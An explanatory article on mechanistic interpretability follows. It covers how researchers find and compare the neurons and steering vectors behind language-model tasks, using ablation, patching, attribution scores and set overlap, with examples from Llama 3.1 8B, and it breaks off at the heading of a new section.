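# Separating the shared and task-specific parts of language model behaviour with neuron sets and steering vectors

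## What it means to split a behaviour into shared and task-specific parts

A large language model performs many different tasks with a single set of weights. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal computations as well as its outputs, has mostly looked for the parts of a model behind one task at a time. Newer work compares tasks to find which parts several of them share and which serve only one. Someone who wants to remove one behaviour from a model without damaging related ones needs to know which parts they share.

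Take three prompts that all end in the same word:

- bread → bread, river → river, house →
- bread → Bread, river → River, house →
- bread → pain, river → rivière, house →

A competent model continues with "house", "House" and "maison". It infers the task from the worked examples, without an explicit instruction or any change to its weights. Researchers call this ability in-context learning.

Repeating a word, capitalising it and translating it into French all seem to require the model to find the word that needs an answer and keep track of which word it is. Repeating may use only this shared machinery, while capitalising adds a change of case and translating adds a French lookup. But a model could give the same three answers in another way. If "house" and "House" are separate entries in its vocabulary, it could get from one to the other by a memorised association, without copying. Researchers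 have to intervene on the model's internals to tell these two explanations apart.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. From there a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, passes up through the layers at every token position. Each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these reads the stream and adds its result back:

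$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output}_\ell + \text{MLP output}_\ell$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the equation over all layers and shows that the stream at any layer is the token's initial vector plus everything the attention blocks and MLPs have added so far. Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to speak of one component's contribution and to ask what would happen without it.

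An attention block consists of several heads, which move information between positions. A head working at the final arrow might fetch something from "house", or from the examples before it. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix, the down-projection, to get back to the width of the stream. A neuron, in the sense used here, is one coordinate of the MLP's activations after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, prefer this location because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so the individual coordinates have a standing that those of the MLP's output lack. (Usage varies: Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, give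 the name to coordinates of attention-head outputs.)

Each neuron has a fixed vector in the down-projection. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation, a single number, and adds the result to the residual stream. This operation is simple, but it is harder to say what the activation represents, because many neurons are polysemantic. Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron as one that activates strongly for two or more distinct concepts and causally affects the behaviour tied to each.

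### Ablation, patching and attribution

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and measuring what the model loses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call using the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

Patching replaces the activation with one from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts these techniques for non-experts, describes a procedure that uses two prompts and three runs. In the example above, a researcher runs the capitalising prompt and saves its activations, runs the repeating prompt normally for comparison, then runs the repeating prompt again with one saved activation in place of its own. If the output moves from "house" towards "House", that activation carried something that distinguishes the two tasks.

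Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. Both prompts here end in "house", so a component that only holds the identity of the word has much the same activation in both runs. Swapping that activation changes nothing, even if both tasks depend on it heavily. To detect this component, the researcher has to vary the word and keep the task constant. The choice of prompts therefore determines whether an experiment can detect the shared part of a behaviour or the part specific to one task. Ablation doesn't rely on a difference between prompts, but it destroys everything the component was doing, relevant or not.

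Both methods need at least one run of the model per component, and a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers therefore often start with attribution, which estimates how much each component contributed to an output, usually from gradients. They then use direct interventions only to check the best candidates.

### Neuron sets and steering vectors

A neuron set is a chosen group of neurons, usually spread over several layers, that a researcher ablates, scales or sets to fixed values together. A steering vector is a vector added to the residual stream during a run in order to change what the model does:

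$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. Replacing an activation discards the input's contribution, whereas adding to it keeps that contribution, so the two interventions can have different effects even at the same site.

A task vector is a steering vector that makes the model perform a task. Researchers extract one from prompts that demonstrate or state the task, for instance by subtracting the average activation under one instruction from the average under another. It changes the model's activations but not its weights. The term "task vector" is also used for a model's fine-tuned weights minus its weights before fine-tuning. Adding that vector to a model's weights produces a different model.

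Let $S_{\text{rep}}$ and $S_{\text{cap}}$ be the neuron sets for repeating and capitalising. Their intersection $S_{\text{rep}} \cap S_{\text{cap}}$ looks like the shared part, and the difference $S_{\text{cap}} \setminus S_{\text{rep}}$ looks like the part that only capitalising uses. With steering vectors, one can subtract the repeating vector from the capitalising vector and call the remainder "capitalisation". Such a split is desirable because a vector taken from activation differences can mix several constituent directions, a problem that *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) addresses.

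The trouble is that the arithmetic cannot fail. For any vector $u$ whatever,

$$v_{\text{cap}} = u + (v_{\text{cap}} - u)$$

and any set of neurons, including one drawn at random, cuts $S_{\text{cap}}$ into an inside and an outside. A decomposition that always exists tells nobody anything about the model. What could be false, and is therefore worth testing, is a claim about what the pieces do. Hence the definitions. A shared component is a neuron set or direction that does the same causal work in several tasks. A task-specific component is what remains of a task's neuron set or vector after the shared component has gone. The second name is provisional, because a remainder may turn out to do nothing at all, or to serve other tasks just as much.

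How much evidence such a claim needs depends on how strong it is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. Claims on the lowest rung are about associations, such as that certain neurons are active whenever the model capitalises. Claims on the second are about interventions, such as that changing those neurons changes how often the model capitalises over some set of prompts. Claims on the third are about counterfactuals, such as that a certain change would have made the model write "House" on a particular prompt where it wrote "house" by mistake. Evidence for a claim on one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Even a successful ablation shows only the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, and ablating other parts of the model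 might have had the same effect.

### Four tests for a proposed split

The first test is necessity: removing the component should destroy the behaviour. Removing anything does some damage, so the comparison has to be with a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, draw a random set from the rest of the model, matched in size and in the types of component it contains, and define

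$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the component}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

A positive value means that the component matters beyond the general damage done by losing that much of the network. A value near zero is harder to interpret because some models have backup components that take over when the usual ones fail, so a component that the model uses can look dispensable.

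Sufficiency runs the other way: the component alone should preserve or produce the behaviour. One version keeps the component running and sets everything outside it to average values. With $m$ for a measure of performance, Arora and colleagues score the result as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{component only}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

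so that 1 means the component recovers the full model's performance. Another version patches the component's activations into a run that lacks the behaviour and checks whether the behaviour appears. That is easier to pass than it sounds. A component late in the network brings with it the results of every earlier step that fed into it, and may look sufficient while depending on all of them. A patch can also succeed by a route that the model never normally uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recounts a case, due to Makelov and colleagues, in which the patched direction joined a part that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output to a part that affected the output but was normally dormant. The answer changed, and the experiment had still not found the natural mechanism.

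A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two toy circuits. In an AND circuit, the output requires both A and B, so breaking either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one when both are broken does not bring it back. In an OR circuit, either A or B is enough, so restoring one restores the behaviour, and breaking only one does no harm. If capitalising splits into shared and task-specific parts, it is an AND circuit, because it needs both the shared machinery that holds the word and the task-specific machinery that changes its case. The case-changing part should therefore be sufficient only when the shared machinery is already running, as it is when the model repeats a word. Activating the case-changing part in that setting should turn "house" into "House".

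Specificity asks whether the damage falls where it should. If the picture is right, removing each component ought to produce this pattern:

| Component removed | Repeat | Capitalise | Translate | An unrelated task, such as addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by the three word tasks | fails | fails | fails | intact |
| Specific to capitalising | intact | fails | intact | intact |
| Specific to translating | intact | intact | fails | intact |

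The last column is needed because a set of neurons whose removal ruins all three word tasks might be their shared component, or it might be something the model needs for any task. Only testing on tasks outside the group can distinguish the two. Some tasks are also more fragile than others. If the slightest disturbance breaks translation, almost any component will look specific to translation. Li and Subramani guard against this by holding the task fixed and varying what they remove. Their specificity gap for a task is the drop in accuracy from ablating the components found for that task, minus the average drop on the same task from ablating the components found for each of the others.

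The remaining test is whether recombining the separated parts of a composite task, one made of two simpler tasks, restores it. For example, if the task is to copy a word and capitalise it, a researcher could keep the copying and case-changing components, ablate the rest, and see whether the model turns "house" into "House". They could also add the two corresponding vectors to a prompt that demonstrates no task. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) uses set operations to combine circuits, the subnetworks responsible for particular operations on strings, so that they cover more complex functions. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) similarly conjectures that the union of the circuits for subtraction and multiplication should be able to represent the circuit for (61 − 45) × 45. A researcher could test this by comparing the union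 with the circuit found directly for the composite task, or by running the union and checking its answer. Running it is the better test, because two circuits may share most of their parts but differ in one that is needed to get the right answer.

The results of all four tests hold only for the prompts and interventions tried. Ablation and steering can also push activations to values the model doesn't normally produce, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing many prompts and comparing the results with controls.

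### Same neurons, similar vectors, same computation

Two tasks share a component when some part of the model performs the same computation in both. That part takes the same information as input, transforms it in the same way, and passes on a result that later layers use in the same way. Two tasks can also use the same neurons, which a researcher establishes by comparing two lists, or have similar vectors, which means that the angle between two directions is small. Neither of these findings is enough to establish a shared component, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating all three as one.

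Two tasks can have similar vectors simply because their prompts are similar. The prompts for repeating and capitalising have the same layout of words and arrows, and both call for a one-word answer. Vectors extracted from them may both encode this layout and so point the same way.

Overlap in components is also not reliable evidence that two tasks share a computation. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) give an example with attention heads instead of neurons in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. Their prompts state which connections are present among three points A, B and C. One task asks whether A connects to B, and another asks whether B connects to C. They switched a model from the first task to the second by adding a task vector at an early layer, leaving the written instruction and the weights unchanged. The same later heads then responded to a different fact and affected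 the components after them differently. A list of the heads in use would show complete overlap between the two tasks, even though the computation had changed.

An attention head is large enough to do several jobs, so sharing a head is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than sharing a neuron. But even a single neuron can be polysemantic and serve two tasks for unrelated reasons. Li and Subramani criticise earlier studies for treating shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm, since every task might need those components. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) contains the same warning about heads that several tasks reuse.

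Patching can test directly for a shared computation. Suppose we run the repeating prompt with "cloud" as its last word, save the activations of the component we think is shared, and put them into the capitalising prompt that ends in "house". If the component holds the word's identity in a form that both tasks can use, the model should write "Cloud". If the model still writes "House", either the component does not determine which word gets capitalised or another part of the model has compensated for the change. If it writes something unrelated to either word, the two tasks probably use the same neurons in different ways.

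## How the neurons behind a task are found

Comparing the neurons behind two tasks requires a list of neurons for each. To make each list, a researcher chooses prompts and a metric for the model's performance on them, scores every neuron by its contribution to that metric, and keeps the highest-scoring neurons. The researcher then intervenes on this set to test whether it has the effect the scores predict. Choices at every step affect whether the list includes the neurons behind the shared part of a behaviour.

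### Choosing prompts and an output measure

Arora and colleagues worked mostly with subject-verb agreement, where the right answer is easy to specify. Their prompts are unfinished sentences in pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which differ only in the number of the subject. In harder sentences another noun comes between the subject and the verb. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". Their measure is a difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

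$$m = \text{logit(are)} - \text{logit(is)}$$

A neuron that raises the scores of both verbs equally has no effect on this difference. It may help the model predict that a verb comes next, but $m$ doesn't capture that contribution because it measures only the choice between singular and plural.

The same thing happens with the capitalising prompt that ends in "house". If $m$ is the logit of "House" minus the logit of "house", the neurons that change the case score highly. A neuron that only encodes the word's identity raises both logits, so its effect on $m$ cancels. If $m$ is the logit of "House" alone, both kinds of neuron can score highly.

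When a prompt has no natural wrong answer whose score can be subtracted, researchers can use the log probability of the model's top answer. They can also use the sum of the five highest logits, as Arora and colleagues did for questions about state capitals.

### Three ways to score a neuron

Ablating neurons one at a time would be slow in Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model behind most of the results below, which has 458,752 of them. Gradients are much cheaper. The gradient of $m$ with respect to a neuron's activation $v$ is the rate at which $m$ changes when $v$ changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network yields it for every neuron. The simplest score multiplies the activation by the gradient:

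$$\text{score}(v) = v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

This approximates how much $m$ would fall if the activation dropped to zero. It is exact if $m$ changes linearly with $v$, and can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose $m$ rises by 2 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat at higher activations. If the activation is 3 on some prompt, the slope there is zero, so the score is zero, although ablating the neuron would lower $m$ by 2.

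Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope over the whole path:

$$\text{IG}(v) = (v_x - v_{x'})\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v \,=\, v_{x'} + \alpha (v_x - v_{x'})} d\alpha$$

Here $v_x$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt, and $v_{x'}$ is its activation on the paired prompt, or zero if there is no pair. In the example, the slope is 2 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and zero for the rest. The average slope is 2/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct answer of 2. In general, if the researcher changes only one neuron's activation, the exact integral equals the change in $m$ that patching that neuron would cause.

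Researchers approximate the integral with an average over a few points. In the example, ten evenly spaced points give 1.8, which is close but not exact. Arora and colleagues also used ten steps, each of which requires a backward pass. They point out that the method has several versions for internal components, with the path running through the model's inputs in some and through the activations themselves in others. Two studies that both report integrated gradients may therefore have computed different quantities.

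Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass, because it makes the model nearly linear first. When computing the gradient, the researcher treats several quantities as constants, fixed at their values on the current prompt. These are the weights with which each attention head mixes information from different positions, the factor that rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, and the part of the MLP's nonlinearity that acts as a gate. The score is then

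$$\text{RelP}(v) = (v_x - v_{x'})\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{linearised}}}{\partial v}$$

One source of curvature remains after this treatment. The MLPs in Llama and most other recent models multiply two functions of the stream, so with a single input $x$ and constants $s$, $a$ and $b$, a neuron's activation has the form $s \cdot ax \cdot bx = sabx^2$. Multiplying $x$ by the gradient of this expression gives $2sabx^2$, which is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such multiplication, since otherwise attribution would double each time a path went through an MLP.

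RelP approximates the share of the output that passed through a neuron, given the attention pattern on that prompt. It does not estimate what would happen if the pattern changed, so a neuron whose only effect is to direct a later attention head towards the right word scores zero, even if ablating it would ruin the answer. This is a drawback for research on shared components, because mechanisms that keep track of a word could well work by directing attention.

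*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also computes attributions through a replacement for the original model, but its replacement contains a cross-layer transcoder, a separate component trained to imitate the MLPs. RelP requires no training and keeps the model's own neurons.

With paired prompts, integrated gradients and RelP both multiply by the difference between a neuron's activations on the two prompts, so, like patching, they miss neurons that are equally active on both. Measuring activations from zero instead avoids this problem. Arora and colleagues repeated their agreement experiments this way, without paired sentences, and relatively small sets of neurons still accounted for the behaviour.

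### How few neurons subject-verb agreement needs

Once every neuron has a score, the researcher keeps either the top $k$ or all those above a threshold. No principle fixes the cut-off, so Arora and colleagues varied it and tested sets of many sizes. They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences of each type and tested the sets on 40 other pairs. One of their two measures was faithfulness, which compares the set running alone with the full model. The other was completeness, which they calculate by ablating the set and leaving everything else running:

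$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\text{set ablated}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A completeness of 0 requires a demanding form of necessity, because removing the set must do as much damage as removing all the components under study.

Earlier studies that compared neurons with other units had mostly used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection. Arora and colleagues used the activations before it and got circuits about 100 times smaller. The down-projection explains much of the difference. It spreads each neuron's contribution over nearly all of the thousands of output coordinates, and each coordinate mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. As a result, neuron scores vary more than output-coordinate scores and include more extreme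 values, so the top few account for more of the total. The highest-scoring output coordinates also come almost entirely from the last two layers, whereas the highest-scoring neurons are spread more evenly through the model. The reduction was again about a hundredfold in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google.

Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many researchers adopted them because they believed individual neurons were too muddled to study. When components were scored with integrated gradients, autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. With RelP the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.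 Using neurons also avoids a problem with autoencoders, which reproduce the activations imperfectly, so a circuit made of their features may need an error term that nobody can interpret.

These results are strong for agreement, where the model chooses between two forms of a verb in sentences built from templates. A task with thousands of possible answers, such as translation, may need far more neurons. The connections within a small set of neurons can also be complex. When Arora and colleagues scored the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

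On a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLPs, RelP did no better than a simpler method based on a single gradient. Both had an average error of 0.08. Different methods can rank different neurons highly, so a comparison between two tasks should at least use the same method for both.

Some neurons in the agreement circuits have recognisable roles. In sentences beginning "The secretaries near the cars", middle-layer neurons at the subject and the preposition after it track whether the subject is plural. One of them, in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in both English and Russian. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons are in very late layers and affect the form of the verb. The layer-17 neuron may be a shared component, since translating a noun or choosing a pronoun also depends on whether the noun is singular or plural. Confirming this would require intervening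 on the neuron during those tasks.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The clearest example of neurons that divide into content and operation comes from the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues traced this question in another model in 2025, using features from a cross-layer transcoder. Arora and colleagues later traced it in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta tuned for conversation.

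The researchers kept every neuron with at least 0.5% of the total attribution, which left 257. They then picked out 23 by hand, using another language model's short descriptions of what activates each neuron. The 23 fell into six groups that match those from the earlier study. To steer a group, the researchers multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Apparent role | Effect of steering on the top answer |
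|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Content: the city in the question | Changed |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Content: the state to look up | Suppressing it gave capitals of other states |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | The concept of a capital | Changed |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | The concept of a state | No change |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Operation: answer with a capital | Changed |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | The answer itself | Changed |

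Suppressing the Texas group changed which state the model answered about, but the model still named a capital. For the "say a capital" group, Arora and colleagues also tested the highest-scoring neuron, in layer 23, on 50 questions of the same kind. In most of them, rescaling that one neuron to some value between zero and twice its normal activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state. In those cases the model identified the right state but did not go on to name its capital. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, describes the same result with features instead of neurons, where interrupting the "capital" step makes the model answer "Texas".

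If the split is real, we should see this pattern, in which either part can fail while the other keeps working. If the "say a capital" neurons carry out a general operation, they should do the same thing for any state, and the results for the layer-23 neuron across 50 questions suggest that at least one of them does. There is weaker evidence that the Texas group holds content other tasks can use, because the published test covers only one question, which is about capitals. A researcher could check by steering the same two neurons while the model answers a question about the largest city in Texas or the state's governor.

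The neurons in the "state" group scored high enough to pass the threshold, and their descriptions fit the question, but steering them did not change the top answer. The group may be redundant because the word "capital" already implies a state, or other components may have compensated. Here, a high attribution score and a plausible description were not enough to predict a visible effect.

The neuron descriptions are less precise than the group names suggest. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is described in terms of words ending in "un". The 23 neurons in these groups are also fewer than a tenth of the 257 that passed the threshold. Steering shows that the chosen groups can change the answer, but not that they would be sufficient without the other 234.

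A neuron can also have two roles, depending on the sign of its activation. In a separate experiment on adding two numbers, Arora and colleagues found a layer-28 neuron whose negative activations contribute when the sum ends in 7 and whose positive activations tend to contribute when it ends in 6. The automatic description of the negative side mentions years and US presidents, but not addition. A list that records only which neurons a task uses would count this neuron as shared between sums ending in 6 and sums ending in 7, even though its activation tends to have opposite signs in the two cases.

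Before analysing the circuits, the researchers removed 12 neurons that were active in every dataset they tried. These neurons would appear in the intersection of almost any two tasks and inflate the apparent overlap. However, removing them may also exclude neurons that every task depends on.

### Looking for neuron groups without naming a task

All of these experiments begin with a task that a person chose, but the model's neurons may not be organised around the same tasks. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started instead from ten million prompts of ordinary web text, encyclopedia articles and mathematics. They looked for groups of neurons that were repeatedly important on the same prompts, then investigated what each group does. Most of the work was done at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

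Each neuron's score is the absolute value of its activation times its gradient, where the gradient is that of the log probability of the model's top answer. The scores were checked against 28 neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had linked to base-10 addition by a more elaborate method. The model uses neurons from this group for plain sums and for questions about hours, months and weekdays. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer included 14 of the 15 known ones for weekdays, but only 17 of the 28 for plain sums. The simpler score can thus miss over a third of a known set. When one task's set is subtracted from another's, a neuron may therefore look specific to capitalising only because the scoring missed it for repeating.

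For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer up to the thirtieth, at the final token only. They then built a graph in which each point is a neuron and a line joins two neurons that appear together unusually often. Raw counts would be misleading, because two unrelated neurons that each make the list on 1% of ten million prompts will appear together on about 1,000 of them by chance. The researchers therefore kept a line only if the number of prompts on which both neurons made the list was at least eight standard deviations above the number expected from their individual frequencies.

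The researchers then divided the neurons into communities with a standard algorithm for finding clusters in graphs. They ran it at six resolutions, from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that appeared on the list for more than a fifth of all prompts. At least three of these, in layers 2, 5 and 13, are among the 12 that Arora and colleagues removed.

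So far this is only correlation. To test a community causally, Shilov and colleagues took new prompts and measured how far an ablation moved the model's probabilities for the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With $p$ for the intact model's distribution, a community had to meet three conditions on the same prompt and in the same layers:

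$$D(p \,\|\, p_{\text{community removed}}) \ge 0.7$$

$$D(p \,\|\, p_{\text{layers removed}}) \ge 0.7$$

$$D(p \,\|\, p_{\text{only community kept}}) \le 0.2$$

The first condition tests necessity and the third tests sufficiency. The second rules out layers that contribute nothing to a prediction, where any set of neurons would appear sufficient. "Layers removed" means the researchers set all the MLP neurons in the tested layers to zero except the always-on ones. They also kept the always-on neurons in the sufficiency test, and left the attention heads and all the other layers running. A community that passes can therefore stand in for the MLPs of the tested layers. This is a much weaker claim than saying it could produce the behaviour alone.

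One community consists of six neurons, each in a different layer from 2 to 14 (counting from 0), that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top answer is "essential". Without the six neurons, it is "crucial", which has a similar meaning but is ungrammatical after "an". The community therefore seems to constrain the word's form, while other parts of the model supply its meaning.

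The researchers tested the six neurons on 8,000 prompts that end in "an", chosen regardless of whether the community had passed on them. Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the tested layers, gave a median of 0.053. Removing nearly all the neurons in those layers gave 3.15, less than removing the six alone. This may be because, without the community, the remaining neurons push the model towards words that don't fit.

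To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts where the community had passed, with the other neurons in those layers ablated except the always-on ones:

| Community neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the layer-14 neuron | 0.68 |
| Only the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.07 |
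| All except the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.65 |
| All except the layer-14, layer-5 and layer-12 neurons | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

In redundant voting, the neurons in a community contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace one another. As in an OR circuit, ablating them one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them matters, so researchers have to test necessity by ablating the whole set. But some communities are less redundant, such as one that copies words from the context and depends heavily on a single neuron.

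Some communities support several tasks that a person would list separately. One community of 42 neurons supports explicit multiplication, such as "2\*8=", prime factorisation, and the conversion of kilometres to miles. Without these neurons, the model completes "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. This is good evidence for a shared component, because the researchers intervened on the same neurons in each of these settings. The evidence would be stronger if they had also patched the neurons' activations from one setting into another.

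At least one community passed the three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. Passing in a single layer is enough to count, so for most of these prompts the community accounts for only part of the prediction. The figure falls to 8.7% when a community must pass in at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% when it must pass in at least twelve. Some of these passes are due to chance. In a smaller run, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities, keeping their sizes and layers the same, and the shuffled communities still passed on about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. In the same run, communities built from the size of activations alone, without the gradient, passed on 2.7% of prompts, no more than the shuffled ones. The gradient is therefore worth computing, because a neuron that is highly active during a task may have little to do with the answer.

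For the other nine-tenths of prompts, the model may rely on computations that involve too many neurons to form a small group, or the search may have missed the groups that exist. The search covered only the final token, so it could not find a group in which some neurons read the 2 and the 5 in "2+5=" and others add them at the end. The explained prompts also mostly involve simple regularities. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the communities from one resolution. It classified 42.3% as completing common phrases such as "each other", 19.5% as suppressing a particular word, and 3.7% as retrieval and computation, the class that includes copying and arithmetic.

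The clustering also makes shared neurons hard to find. At each resolution, the algorithm assigns each neuron to exactly one community, so it has to place a neuron that works with two groups in one of them or in neither. Pooling the six resolutions allows some overlap, but to find the neurons two tasks share, a researcher still has to make a separate list for each task and compare them.

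## Intersecting and subtracting neuron sets

With a list of neurons for each task, a researcher can take the intersection $S_{\text{rep}} \cap S_{\text{cap}}$ (the neurons on both lists), the difference $S_{\text{cap}} \setminus S_{\text{rep}}$ (those on the capitalising list alone) or the union $S_{\text{rep}} \cup S_{\text{cap}}$ (those on either list). The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the size of the intersection by the size of the union:

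$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index is 0 when the lists have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It can look low even when the lists have a lot in common. For example, if two lists of 100 neurons share 50, their union contains 150 neurons and the index is 50/150, or about 0.33.

### Overlap by chance

Two lists can overlap by accident. Suppose they contain $a$ and $b$ neurons drawn at random from a model with $N$. Each neuron on one list has a probability of $b/N$ of being on the other, so the lists share $ab/N$ neurons on average. The top 0.1% of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B is 459 neurons, and two random lists of that length share

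$$\frac{459 \times 459}{458{,}752} \approx 0.46$$

neurons on average. Most pairs of random lists would share one neuron or none, so an overlap of 30 would need an explanation.

The overlap may still have an uninteresting explanation. If the neurons that matter for almost any task sit in the same few layers, the lists come from a smaller pool and will share more neurons by chance. For lists drawn entirely from the last 8 of the model's 32 layers, $N$ falls to 114,688 and the expected overlap rises to 1.8. List length matters even more, because doubling the length of both lists quadruples the expected overlap. Two random lists that each contain 5% of the model's neurons would share more than 1,100 neurons on average.

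### From an overlap to a shared capability

Researchers have often read an overlap as a sign of a shared mechanism. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues of two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One is to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and the other is to name the colour of an object. The two tasks had 78% of their attention heads in common, which Merullo and colleagues took as evidence of a shared algorithm. Applied to neurons, the reasoning goes like this:

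1. Attribution finds the neurons that a task needs.
2. A neuron found for two tasks does the same job in both.
3. So the neurons found for both tasks are the capability that the tasks share.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if both premises were true, because the neurons on both lists might be used for every other task too. They might also implement only part of the shared capability, with the rest in attention heads or in neurons just below the cut-off.

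The premise about attribution is already doubtful. Li and Subramani scored the same tasks with RelP and with EAP-IG, a version of integrated gradients whose path runs through the model's inputs. For a given task, the neuron lists from the two methods had an average Jaccard index of only 0.16. For attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the index was 0.23, compared with 0.56 for two different tasks scored with EAP-IG, so changing the method altered the list more than changing the task did. The two methods can't both be giving complete lists of what a task needs.

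An intersection leaves out every neuron that is missing from any of its lists. If each list includes 70% of the neurons that two tasks really share, and the misses are independent, the intersection includes 49% of them. With four tasks, it would include 24%.

A list can also capture something other than the ability being studied. When Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples of the task about two people. Ablating all 256 left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own highest-scoring features lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name vary from one example to the next. If repeating and capitalising behaved this way, their intersection might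 contain the neurons for arrows and commas but leave out the ones that hold the word.

The premise that a neuron has the same function in both tasks is hard to check, because it requires identifying that function. Arithmetic is one of the few areas where this is possible. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied Llama 3 8B on the same sums written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They took the neurons that were on the lists for all three formats and classified each by the pattern in the inputs that activate it most, such as an operand within a certain range or a result with a certain remainder. A neuron can belong to more than one class.

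On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same classification in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other three operations. Exact agreement is a strict criterion, and partial agreement was much higher, with an average Jaccard index of 0.75 between a neuron's families in one format and its families in another. A typical shared neuron therefore has a similar but not identical role in each format. This supports the premise fairly well, but the three formats are ways of writing the same calculation. There is less reason to expect such agreement between different tasks, such as capitalising a word and translating it.

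Some neurons are active on almost every prompt, such as the 12 that Arora and colleagues removed and the 17 that Shilov and colleagues set aside. These neurons may satisfy both premises without being specific to the two tasks. Li and Subramani looked for similarly general components, larger than single neurons, in Llama 3.2 3B by intersecting the sets for six tasks, most of them unrelated. They found 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token, which is common in heads when there is no relevant information to copy from other tokens.

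Another head, in layer 15, directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in sentences about two people. Because it attends to the important words in both tasks, it is plausibly part of a general capability for keeping track of a word. The evidence so far shows only where the head attends, on 16 prompts per task, not how removing it would affect either task.

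### Splitting the sets for six tasks

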